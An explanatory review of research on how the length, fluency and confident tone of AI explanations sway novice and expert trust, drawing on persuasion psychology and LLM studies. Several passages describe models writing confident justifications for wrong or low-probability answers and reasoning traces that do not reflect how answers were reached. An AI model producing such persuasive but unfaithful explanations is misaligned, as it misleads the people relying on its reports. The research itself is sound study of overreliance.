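# How the length, fluency and confident tone of AI explanations affect trust among novices and experts

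## What it means for an explanation to persuade without informing

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons for their answers. Readers often judge the answer by those reasons, especially when they know little about the subject. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and machine learning have studied whether such explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, or only make them more willing to accept whatever the model produced. Much of that work concerns how long an explanation is, how easily it reads and how certain it sounds.

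Take a physics question that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, put to a model. A 1.5 kg cart rolls into a 0.5 kg cart that is standing still, and the two stick together. Which quantity do both carts have in equal amount right afterwards: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? The answer is velocity, because the carts now move as one. Suppose a model answers "linear momentum" and adds: "Possibly because collisions conserve momentum, but I am not sure." Or suppose it gives the same answer and adds this:

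> The answer is clearly linear momentum. In a collision like this one, the total momentum before the impact equals the total momentum after it. The moving cart passes momentum to the stationary cart, and because the two then travel as a single body, they definitely have the same momentum. Kinetic energy cannot be the answer, since some of it turns into heat when the carts stick.

Both versions defend the same wrong answer for the same reason. Most of the longer one is true. The mistake is a single step, which infers that the carts have equal shares of the total momentum because that total stays constant. Momentum is mass times velocity, so the heavier cart has three times as much. A reader who remembers that formula can find the mistake in either version, but other readers have little to go on beyond the wording, which is longer, smoother and more assured in the second version without being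 any closer to the truth.

### What a language model's explanation is

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from the text so far. It generates its explanation the same way as its answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model computed the answer. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it, so the model may produce a confident argument for an answer to which it gave a low probability.

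Users see such explanations in three forms, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows all three for one integral from an Indian engineering entrance exam. One form is the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. DeepSeek R1's trace for the integral is long and untidy. It introduces a trick for integrals with symmetric limits, questions whether the trick applies, derives it again, integrates by parts, and ends with remarks on the output format. Another form is a summary of the trace, which is shorter and neater. GPT-4o-mini condensed R1's trace to fewer than 250 words and left out the second-guessing.

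A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is chosen. Here a third model, DeepSeek V3, was given the question and R1's answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. V3 never saw R1's work, so it could not report how R1 reached the answer.

Even the raw trace is an unreliable record of what the model did. Palod and colleagues cite research in which models did not always follow their own traces, and other work in which a trace's correctness was only loosely related to the answer's correctness. A reader therefore cannot treat any of these texts as a log, and the reasons they give may or may not be good.

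### Why people's judgments of this text matter

People can act on an explanation that persuades without informing them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented. The paper also examines 489,283 real exchanges, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. When users were replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. This shows that visible checking is the exception, but it doesn't measure blind acceptance, because some of the other users may have checked elsewhere, which a chat log cannot show.

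Developers also use human judgments to train the models. In a common method, people compare several outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they preferred. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so a model trained on those preferences may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Developers now also use AI models as judges in both training and evaluation, but replacing human raters with them does not obviously help. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary explanations made most of the AI judges they tested accept more wrong answers.

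### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of an explanation that can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. The three that matter most here are length, fluency and confident tone.

Length is the easiest of these features to see. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 give the same correct answer to the cart question in nine ways, combining a long, short or missing explanation with a statement that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Across their multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

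Confident tone, the other feature they varied, is wording that signals certainty, such as "clearly" or "definitely", as opposed to hedged wording, such as "might" or "appears to". Fluency is how easy a text is to read and understand, though psychologists also use the word for how easy it feels to process. For example, "The carts stick together, so they have the same momentum" is more fluent than "Momentum is that which the carts, adhesion having occurred, possess in equal measure", though both sentences are equally wrong.

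Under this definition, a cue can still correlate with correctness in a particular model, but the direction of the correlation is not stable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones in nearly all the reasoning models tested. On *KAIO* (2025), a set of hard questions in Korean, length did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers for most models, but GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens (the pieces of text that models produce) when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong. These totals probably consist mostly of reasoning text, much of which an ordinary user never sees. Still, a reader who had learned from one model that longer answers are more likely to be right would be misled by another.

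In real answers the cues also occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them persuades readers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that cutting training answers to a target length also removed hedges, clarifying questions and lists, so the study could not separate the effect of length from that of style.

Explanations that differ in tone can also differ in content. In Steyvers and colleagues' explanations of the cart question, the short, confident one supports the right answer but contains the false claim that collisions conserve velocity. The short, unsure one gives a different reason. A physicist who preferred the unsure version might be reacting to the physics rather than the tone.

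### Acceptance and discrimination

An explanation persuades without informing when it raises an evaluator's acceptance rate but leaves their discrimination unchanged. The acceptance rate is the share of AI answers that the evaluator judges correct or follows. Discrimination is how well the evaluator tells right answers from wrong ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 50 are right and 50 are wrong. Without explanations, evaluators accept 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. One kind of explanation raises acceptance of both by 15 percentage points. Another kind raises acceptance of the right answers only. The table gives averages over many evaluators, so some counts include half an answer.

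| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 |
| Acceptance of both rises | 37.5 of 50 (75%) | 27.5 of 50 (55%) | 60 |
| Acceptance of right answers rises | 37.5 of 50 (75%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 67.5 |

Evaluators judge correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. In the middle row, they gain 7.5 correct judgments on the right answers and lose 7.5 on the wrong ones, so their accuracy stays at 60%. They accept 65 answers instead of 50 but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

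The cancellation depends on the even split. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, *r* the acceptance rate for right answers and *w* the rate for wrong ones, then

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the same 15-point rise in acceptance of both lifts people's accuracy from 60% to 69%, even though they accept 11 wrong answers instead of 8. An explanation that only persuades will thus look useful whenever the AI is mostly right. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right and four wrong answers because, with a nearly perfect model, people who trust everything do well and every type of explanation seems to work.

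Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures each quantity separately. It converts the acceptance rates into positions on a bell curve, written *z*. Discrimination is then *d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*), and the evaluator's threshold for accepting is *c* = −½ [*z*(*r*) + *z*(*w*)]. A lower *c* means the evaluator accepts more readily. In the example, *d′* starts at 0.51 and *c* at 0. The explanation that raises both rates lowers *c* to −0.40 but raises *d′* only to 0.55. The one that raises acceptance of right answers alone raises *d′* to 0.93. Cai and colleagues found the first pattern in their AI judges. On average, the threshold fell with no clear change in discrimination, and most of the damage did not show up in the overall accuracy score.

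In some studies, participants give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Steyvers and colleagues paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured discrimination as the share of pairs in which the right answer received the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

An experiment with human evaluators produced a result close to the middle row of the table. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change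 detectably. In an exploratory comparison, which carries less weight than the main result, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against inferring either from how often people agree with an AI, since that rate mixes good advice with bad. Trust questionnaires don't settle the matter either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, usually unintended, and a person can distrust a system and still follow it. Studies need acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, because an evaluator who rejects everything never overrelies but also rejects every right answer.

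### Experts and novices

An expert here is someone who knows enough about the subject to check at least some of an explanation's content. A novice can read the explanation but cannot check it from personal knowledge. The same person can be an expert on one question and a novice on another, as when a heart surgeon who has forgotten school physics is asked a physics question. An expert doesn't need to be able to produce the answer unaided, because spotting a false step is often easier than finding the right ones. Psychologists have several accounts of why the two groups might treat surface cues differently, but to test any of them, researchers must first sort people correctly, and the usual ways of doing so are rough.

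Credentials in a field don't show that someone can check a particular explanation, because it may depend on facts they never learned. Test scores come closer, but answering questions and judging someone else's answers are different skills. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, first answered on their own and then saw suggestions from two AI systems. A team's skill at answering did not predict its skill at using the AI. Middling teams struck the best balance, while one of the strong teams dismissed too many correct suggestions and one of the weak teams gave up correct answers for wrong ones. Nine teams are too few to establish a rule, but the result gives reason to doubt that a test score measures the ability to check an explanation.

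Self-reported expertise does not always predict how well people judge answers. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who rated their own expertise on a topic above 50% with those who rated it lower, and found no reliable difference in how well the two groups told right answers from wrong. Palod and colleagues instead had participants rate their familiarity with each problem. When shown only the AI's answer, people who said they knew the solution judged 80% of cases correctly, compared with about 47% for everyone else. The group who said they knew the solution was probably small, because the researchers had recruited people who would find the problems too hard. The results may differ because people's ratings of a single problem are a better guide than their ratings of a whole topic.

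A more direct method is to have people answer each question before they see the AI's output. Raees and Papangelis found some version of this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. But 20 of the 22 also relied on laypeople or crowd workers, so researchers have mostly used the procedure to study novices.

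## Why readers might use surface cues, and why knowledge might change this

A reader who has forgotten the formula for momentum can still see that one explanation of the cart problem is longer and sounds more confident than the other. Psychologists studying persuasion examined how people use such features decades before language models existed. Their theories make mostly similar predictions about novices but different ones about how much knowledge protects experts from being swayed by these features.

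### The effort of checking an argument

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, people work through the arguments and ask whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb to something easy to notice, such as whether the speaker is an expert. This takes less effort but is less reliable, so people will sometimes accept conclusions they would have rejected after reading closely, and reject others they would have accepted. Chaiken expected people to read closely when they cared more about accuracy than about saving effort.

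Length can trigger a rule of this kind. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) suggests that people may learn that "length implies strength" if the strong messages they have seen were usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones. Someone using this rule could accept the longer cart explanation without forming any view about momentum. Wood and colleagues expected length to matter less to people who could recall relevant facts and experiences, because these people could check the arguments against what they remembered. An experiment with students partly supported this prediction.

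Petty and Cacioppo (1986) make a similar distinction in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking about a message's arguments in light of what one already knows. The less able or motivated people are to do this, the more they rely on peripheral cues, which can change their minds without any scrutiny of the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking an exam. The prepared student checks each option against the material, while the unprepared one uses rules about exams, such as "a" seldom being the correct answer. The unprepared student may think hard about these rules without thinking about the subject. Similarly, a novice reading a model's physics answer can reason carefully about what trustworthy explanations usually look like rather than about the physics.

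The same feature can also be a cue for one reader and an argument for another. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advert that lists twenty reasons to prefer a brand. Older smokers worried about tar might weigh the reasons, while teenagers who don't smoke might just be impressed by the number. Similarly, a long explanation gives a physicist more steps in which to find a mistake, so extra length could make a wrong answer more convincing to novices but less convincing to experts.

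Under both theories, surface cues can still influence experts. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, stress that a person can use a rule of thumb and examine the arguments at the same time. If the arguments clearly contradict the cue, close reading can cancel its effect. If the two agree, the cue can add to the effect of the arguments. If the arguments are ambiguous, the cue can bias how the person interprets them. In one experiment they describe, people read about a new answering machine in a text attributed to either *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart pamphlet. When the description was ambiguous, even people who had been given reason to read carefully thought better of the machine if the text was attributed to *Consumer Reports*, the more credible source.

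That experiment varied the source, not the length or tone, but the same process could affect an expert reading an AI explanation. An expert who finds an obvious arithmetic error should reject the answer however well it reads. But if a step could be either a harmless shortcut or a real mistake, the expert might accept it because the explanation is polished.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

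Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, define processing fluency as the subjective ease with which a person processes something. They argue that people who are unsure whether a statement is true treat this ease as evidence that it is. Repetition, clear print, rhyme and coherent text can all make a statement easier to process, and people seem unable to tell which of them produced the feeling of ease. This feeling is sometimes informative, because a valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one (*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, 2024). But a well-written explanation of a wrong answer could produce the same feeling.

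Most of the evidence for this theory is that people judge repeated statements true more often than new ones. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, note that other ways of making statements easier to process, such as stronger visual contrast, have given mixed results. Applying the theory to the prose style of AI explanations is therefore partly a guess.

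Psychologists also disagree about what happens when people know the facts. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, compared two models. In one, people search their memory first, and fluency matters only if the search fails. In the other, people search their memory only if fluency has not already settled the matter. Let *K* be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant fact, *F* the probability that fluency leads them to answer "true", and *G* the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The probability of judging a false statement true is then

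knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*.

Suppose *F* is 0.3 and *G* is 0.5. For a novice who knows nothing relevant, *K* is 0 and both models give 65%. For an expert with a *K* of 0.9, the knowledge-first model gives 6.5% and the fluency-first model gives 33.5%. Because the models make the same prediction for novices, researchers can only tell which is right by testing people who know the answer.

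Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revised the knowledge-first model, found that it fitted the earlier data about as well as the fluency-first model, and reported two new experiments that favored it. The newer work gives some reason to expect that knowledge protects people, though repetition still slightly raised belief in plainly implausible false statements. Both papers studied short factual claims, which people can check by recalling one fact. The mistake in the cart explanation takes longer to find because the reader has to follow an argument, so even a physicist might have a lower *K* for it.

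### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

In 1995, J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen proposed a theory of confident tone called the confidence heuristic. It assumes that people usually express about as much confidence as their information warrants, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ben knows nothing about either place, while Ava has heard from her sister that one is much better. If Ava sounds sure, Ben should go along with her even if she gives no reason.

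This works because both friends want a good meal. Pulford and colleagues contrast it with a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. The dealer probably knows more about the car than the customer, but has a reason to sound confident whether or not the promise is true. A language model's tone may also be a poor guide to its knowledge, because an instruction can change the tone without changing the answer, as in Steyvers and colleagues' cart explanations.

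Pulford and colleagues expect the confidence heuristic to matter most when people cannot easily put their reasons into words, as when judging which of two shapes is larger. When people can give reasons, a good argument can persuade even when it is stated without much confidence. AI explanations contain reasons, so tone should matter less to readers who can evaluate them. Novices may be no more able to evaluate those reasons than if the AI had given none.

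Confidence can also backfire when a speaker turns out to be wrong. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found in *Cheap talk and credibility* that people rely on the confidence heuristic when feedback about an adviser's accuracy is unavailable or costly. Experts can get some of that feedback by checking an explanation themselves. After catching several mistakes in confident explanations, they might stop treating a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, while a novice who never learns which answers were wrong would have no reason to change.

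A confident tone might even lower trust in an answer. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. Reflective people are not necessarily experts, but a specialist who knows that a question is hard could reasonably distrust an answer that expresses no doubt.

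### What a surface cue is worth

Surface cues can be real evidence of a person's knowledge, because someone who knows little about a subject usually struggles to talk about it at length and in detail. In Pulford and colleagues' experiments, the partner with better information tended to be more confident and more persuasive. On this account, readers are right to use these cues until they meet a source that can produce them without knowing the subject.

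Reber and Unkelbach defend fluency in a similar way. They argue that treating a familiar statement as true beats guessing if most of the statements a person has encountered were true. But their calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The probability that a fluent statement is true then equals the share of true statements among those the person has encountered, and fluency doesn't help the person tell which ones are true. Similarly, a language model might write equally smooth explanations for its right and wrong answers. A reader could still be justified in trusting the model if it was usually right, but the smoothness would give no further reason to trust it.

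Log odds make this exact. Odds compare the probability that an answer is right with the probability that it is wrong, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. On this scale, separate pieces of evidence add up:

posterior log odds = prior log odds + evidence from checking the content + evidence attributed to the surface cue.

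Each piece of evidence adds the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is how often the reader would expect to see that evidence with a right answer divided by how often with a wrong one. Suppose a reader has learned from dealing with people that 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers come with a long, assured explanation. The ratio is 3, so the cue adds ln 3, or about 1.10. If a model gives such explanations with 60% of both its right and its wrong answers, the cue should add ln 1, which is 0. A reader who still adds the 1.10 learned from people gives the model's answer too much credit. Simple addition also assumes that the check and the cue are independent given whether the answer is right, which is only roughly true because longer explanations contain more to check.

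Suppose a novice and an expert both start with a 50% belief that "linear momentum" is the right answer to the cart question. The novice cannot check the explanation, so the check term is 0. The expert notices that the heavier cart must have more momentum. If the expert thinks such an apparent error is 50 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, the check term is −ln 50, or −3.91. The table also includes an expert who has only a slight doubt and an expert who never checks.

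| Reader | Evidence from checking | Belief without the cue | Belief with the cue (+1.10) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| Expert who finds the mistake | −3.91 | 2.0% | 5.7% | +3.7 points |
| Expert with a slight doubt | −0.69 | 33% | 60% | +27 points |
| Expert who does not check | 0 | 50% | 75% | +25 points |

The cue moves the novice almost seven times as far as the expert who finds the mistake, even though both give it the same weight. A small effect on experts may therefore mean that stronger evidence outweighed the cue, not that they have learned to discount it. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by giving experts questions on which checking yields little. Experts would then move less than novices only if they had learned to distrust the cue.

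Partial knowledge may not protect readers from surface cues. The expert with a slight doubt thinks the answer is probably wrong until the cue makes it seem probably right, which is a slightly larger change in belief than the novice's.

The model can also be used to estimate how often readers would accept wrong answers. Suppose that half the answers are right, every explanation carries the cue, and readers accept any answer they think more likely right than wrong. Under the standard bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, the cue lowers the threshold *c* by 1.10 divided by *d′*, the reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers accepted would rise from 40% to 97% among people who know a little (*d′* = 0.5) and from 11% to 21% among experts (*d′* = 2.5). Even these experts would accept about twice as many wrong answers as before, with no change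 in *d′*. Real readers are unlikely to be so mechanical, and 97% is surely too high.

### Experts who do not check

In the log-odds model, knowledge helps only if the reader uses it. Petty and Cacioppo separate the ability to examine an argument from the motivation to do so. Knowledge of the topic contributes to ability, while distraction or a text that is hard to follow can reduce it. Motivation depends partly on whether the topic matters to the reader. An unmotivated expert will rely on cues, as will a motivated novice who lacks the knowledge to examine the argument.

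A good surface cue may also stop an expert from checking. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, people aim for a certain level of confidence in their judgment, and they process information systematically only if easier methods don't get them to that level. For the expert in the last row of the table, using belief in the answer as a rough measure of confidence, the cue alone raises confidence from 50% to 75%. If 70% is enough for the task, the expert has no reason to read further and never finds the mistake, but someone who wanted to be 90% sure would keep reading. By the same reasoning, experts who feel sure of themselves from the start might check less than cautious ones.

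Research on repeated claims suggests that people don't always use what they know. The British Psychological Society describes a study by Nadia Brashier and colleagues in which checking a false claim against their own knowledge could keep people from believing it when it was repeated, though they might need a nudge to check. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (2025) likewise reports that repetition did not increase belief when people focused on accuracy.

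A warning or a reward for accuracy should therefore help an inattentive expert more than an attentive novice, unless the novice can look things up. A heart surgeon who skims an AI explanation about cardiology could judge it better by slowing down. But the same surgeon could read an explanation about the cart question twice and still have mostly its length and tone to judge it by.

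## Experiments with explanations written or spoken by people

Psychologists have tested these theories by changing one feature of a text or talk and keeping the rest as constant as they could.

### Long and short arguments

Wood and colleagues tested whether length matters less to people who know a topic. They first measured how much 120 psychology students knew about preserving the environment. The students had two minutes to list facts and beliefs about the topic and two more to list things they had done to preserve the environment. The 39 who listed fewer than four items in total formed the low-knowledge group, and the 40 who listed more than six formed the high-knowledge group.

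One or two weeks later, each student read an invented interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation. Some students read strong arguments, such as that environmental rules slow growth and raise unemployment, with evidence from sources like the *Wall Street Journal*. Others read weak arguments, such as that a third world war would leave nobody to enjoy the environment, with support from people like a friend's father on the board of a car company.

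Each argument also had a long form, averaging about 160 words, and a short form, averaging 83 words for strong arguments and 71 for weak ones. The two forms gave essentially the same information, and people in a pretest rated them about equally strong and equally easy to follow.

The students then gave their own opinion on a 15-point scale, where higher numbers meant more opposition to preservation and so more agreement with the speaker. The table shows averages of the published group means, which Wood and colleagues adjusted for the students' earlier opinions.

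| Knowledge | Long message | Short message | Effect of length | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Effect of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4 | 3.9 | +1.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 | −0.8 |
| Medium | 4.1 | 3.9 | +0.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | +0.8 |
| High | 3.5 | 3.4 | +0.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.1 |

Long messages persuaded the low-knowledge students more than short ones (*F* = 6.73, *p* < .05), but length made no detectable difference to the others. Strong arguments persuaded the high-knowledge students more than weak ones (*F* = 3.94, *p* < .05). The long message with weak arguments persuaded the low-knowledge students most, though the slight advantage of weak arguments over strong ones in this group could easily be chance.

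The statistics don't quite support a split between novices and experts, because an effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both. Wood and colleagues needed a significant interaction between length and knowledge to show that length mattered more to the low-knowledge students, and they didn't find one (*p* < .17). The interaction between argument quality and knowledge came closer to significance (*p* < .07). Each combination of knowledge, length and quality had only 8 to 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a real difference or exaggerated a small one.

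Students also rated the speaker as more expert when his message was long, and the analysis found no sign that this depended on their knowledge. The averages run against the theory. On a 15-point scale, a long message raised his perceived expertise by 2.2 points in the high-knowledge group, 0.5 in the medium group and nothing in the low-knowledge group. With so few students in each condition, that order may be noise. Still, length clearly affected how students who knew the topic rated the speaker, even though it didn't change their opinions on the topic. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students noticed the length but also read the arguments closely, and that the arguments outweighed it.

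The low-knowledge students also saw a difference in quality, rating the validity of the strong arguments at an average of 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones at 6.4, but their opinions didn't follow these ratings. People's ratings of an explanation therefore don't show whether they accept its conclusion. Wood and colleagues think the students may have noticed superficial signs of quality, such as a newspaper's name, without trusting those signs enough to change their minds.

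It is also unclear how much of the result comes from knowledge. In a pretest, people who could recall more about the environment also cared more about it. The number of past actions people recalled predicted opinion change better than the number of beliefs did, and a student who remembers doing several things to help the environment has reasons besides knowing the facts to resist an attack on it. However, recall about an unrelated topic did not predict opinion change, so general thoughtfulness is an unlikely explanation. Because the question was a matter of opinion, the experiment couldn't show whether length made anyone accept a wrong answer.

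### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues published experiments that compared good explanations with deliberately bad ones. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble seeing another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Either explanation could also mention that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which gives a location in the brain but no reason for the mistake.

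*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an experiment in which Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations but not the experts'. The experts rated good explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

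In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that the neuroscience attracted students who were learning about the brain more than it attracted novices, which suggests that a little training doesn't always help. The students may have learned that brain findings matter but not how to tell when a finding explains nothing.

Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma (0) to a research or teaching post in neuroscience or a related field (5). Each person rated up to four explanations, drawn from a set covering 18 psychological phenomena, on a scale from −3 to +3. The effect of the added neuroscience depended on expertise (*p* < 0.001) and changed direction at a level of expertise that can be calculated from the published coefficients.

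Their model estimates the log odds that a person gives a higher rather than a lower rating. It rescales expertise by subtracting the average level, 2.223, and dividing by the standard deviation, 1.454. The effect of adding neuroscience is then

0.326 − 0.446 × (level − 2.223) / 1.454.

The effect of the neuroscience is zero at a level of about 3.3, between a natural science degree (3) and a PhD in neuroscience or a related field (4). The neuroscience raises ratings below that level and lowers them above it. The table gives the effect at each level as a multiplier for the odds of a higher rating.

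| Level of expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating with neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| 1: high school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| 2: general university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| 3: natural science degree | 73 | × 1.1 |
| 4: PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| 5: postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

In the same model, the odds of a higher rating were about 2.0 times as high for a good explanation as for a bad one. For someone whose education ended with high school, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain therefore raised the odds about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one.

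A note under the published coefficients gives "present" as the baseline for neuroscience. If that were right, the signs would be reversed, and neuroscience would have put novices off and attracted experts. The paper's text and graphs show the opposite, so the note is probably a mistake. The crossing point is 3.3 either way, but this figure is rough. Moving the 0.326 to either end of its 95% confidence interval puts the crossing point at 2.7 or 3.9. The model also assumes that each step up the scale has the same effect, although the lower steps measure general education and only the top two measure training in neuroscience.

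Väth and colleagues had also predicted that experts would be better at telling good explanations from bad ones. The experts in this study resisted the neuroscience cue, but they were not significantly better at this. Overall, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap on a seven-point scale, and some experienced academics gave two or three points to explanations that only restated the finding. The neuroscience did not detectably affect good and bad explanations differently. It seems to have shifted ratings up or down as a whole, as a change in an evaluator's threshold would.

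With only 84 people at the top two levels, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for experts. An earlier study, *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), suggests that there is one. It recruited 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. Väth and colleagues report that its experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. That gap is about three times the one in their own study. The scientists' advantage seems to have been narrow, however, because irrelevant technical content still attracted them in fields other than their own.

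Ratings also depend on which explanations are used. In the replication, average ratings varied about as much between the 18 phenomena as between good and bad explanations. Väth and colleagues also used the curse-of-knowledge item alone in a university class from 2008 to 2022, with 887 biology and biochemistry students. On a scale from −2 to 2, students rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, and rated the bad explanation close to zero either way. Adding neuroscience therefore lowered ratings of the good explanation, the reverse of what we would expect if novices were simply impressed by it. The pattern became stable only after about 400 students, and results from single classes sometimes differed considerably from it.

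### Separating length from technical content

The explanations with neuroscience in the 2008 experiments were also longer, so readers might have been responding to length. Weisberg and colleagues separated the two in 2015. They padded the explanations without neuroscience with psychological wording that added nothing, and they trimmed those with neuroscience to match the short ones. Undergraduates and online workers then rated them from −3 to +3. (The paper's abstract counts 322 participants and its method section 381.)

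Length and neuroscience both raised ratings, and neither effect depended on the other. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, while explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Good explanations averaged 0.58, and bad ones, which were only restatements, averaged −0.13. Empty padding therefore raised ratings by almost a third as much as giving an explanation instead of a restatement.

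The effect of length was less consistent than these averages suggest. When Weisberg and colleagues analyzed the four phenomena separately, it was significant for only one. It also appeared only among women, which they could not explain. They describe another team's experiment in which adding irrelevant social psychology made explanations longer but did not improve their ratings. Weisberg and colleagues suspect that readers found the extra material out of place, which would have hidden any benefit of length.

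In another experiment, jargon had no additional effect. Some participants read explanations that mentioned "brain scans" in plain words, while others read about fMRI scans and the parietal lobe. Both kinds of explanation averaged 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations with no neuroscience, so even a plain mention of the brain was enough to raise the average.

Weisberg and colleagues tested whether neuroscience makes people choose worse explanations, which ratings of single explanations can't show. They put a good and a bad explanation side by side and asked people which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither mentioned the brain and in 72.0% when both did. When only the bad one did, the figure fell to 51.7%, so people became worse at telling good explanations from bad. Most of the drop came from the undergraduates,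 some of whom said they took mention of the brain as a sign of quality. One participant preferred an explanation because it "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff".

Väth and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with more than 13,000 laypeople. On average, adding neuroscience to an explanation shifted judgments by 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect. In experiments where each person saw only one version, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but raised agreement with the conclusion by only 0.09. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this split after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. The split matters for AI explanations because, if it holds, studies that ask people how good an explanation is will overstate how much a surface cue changes what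 they accept.

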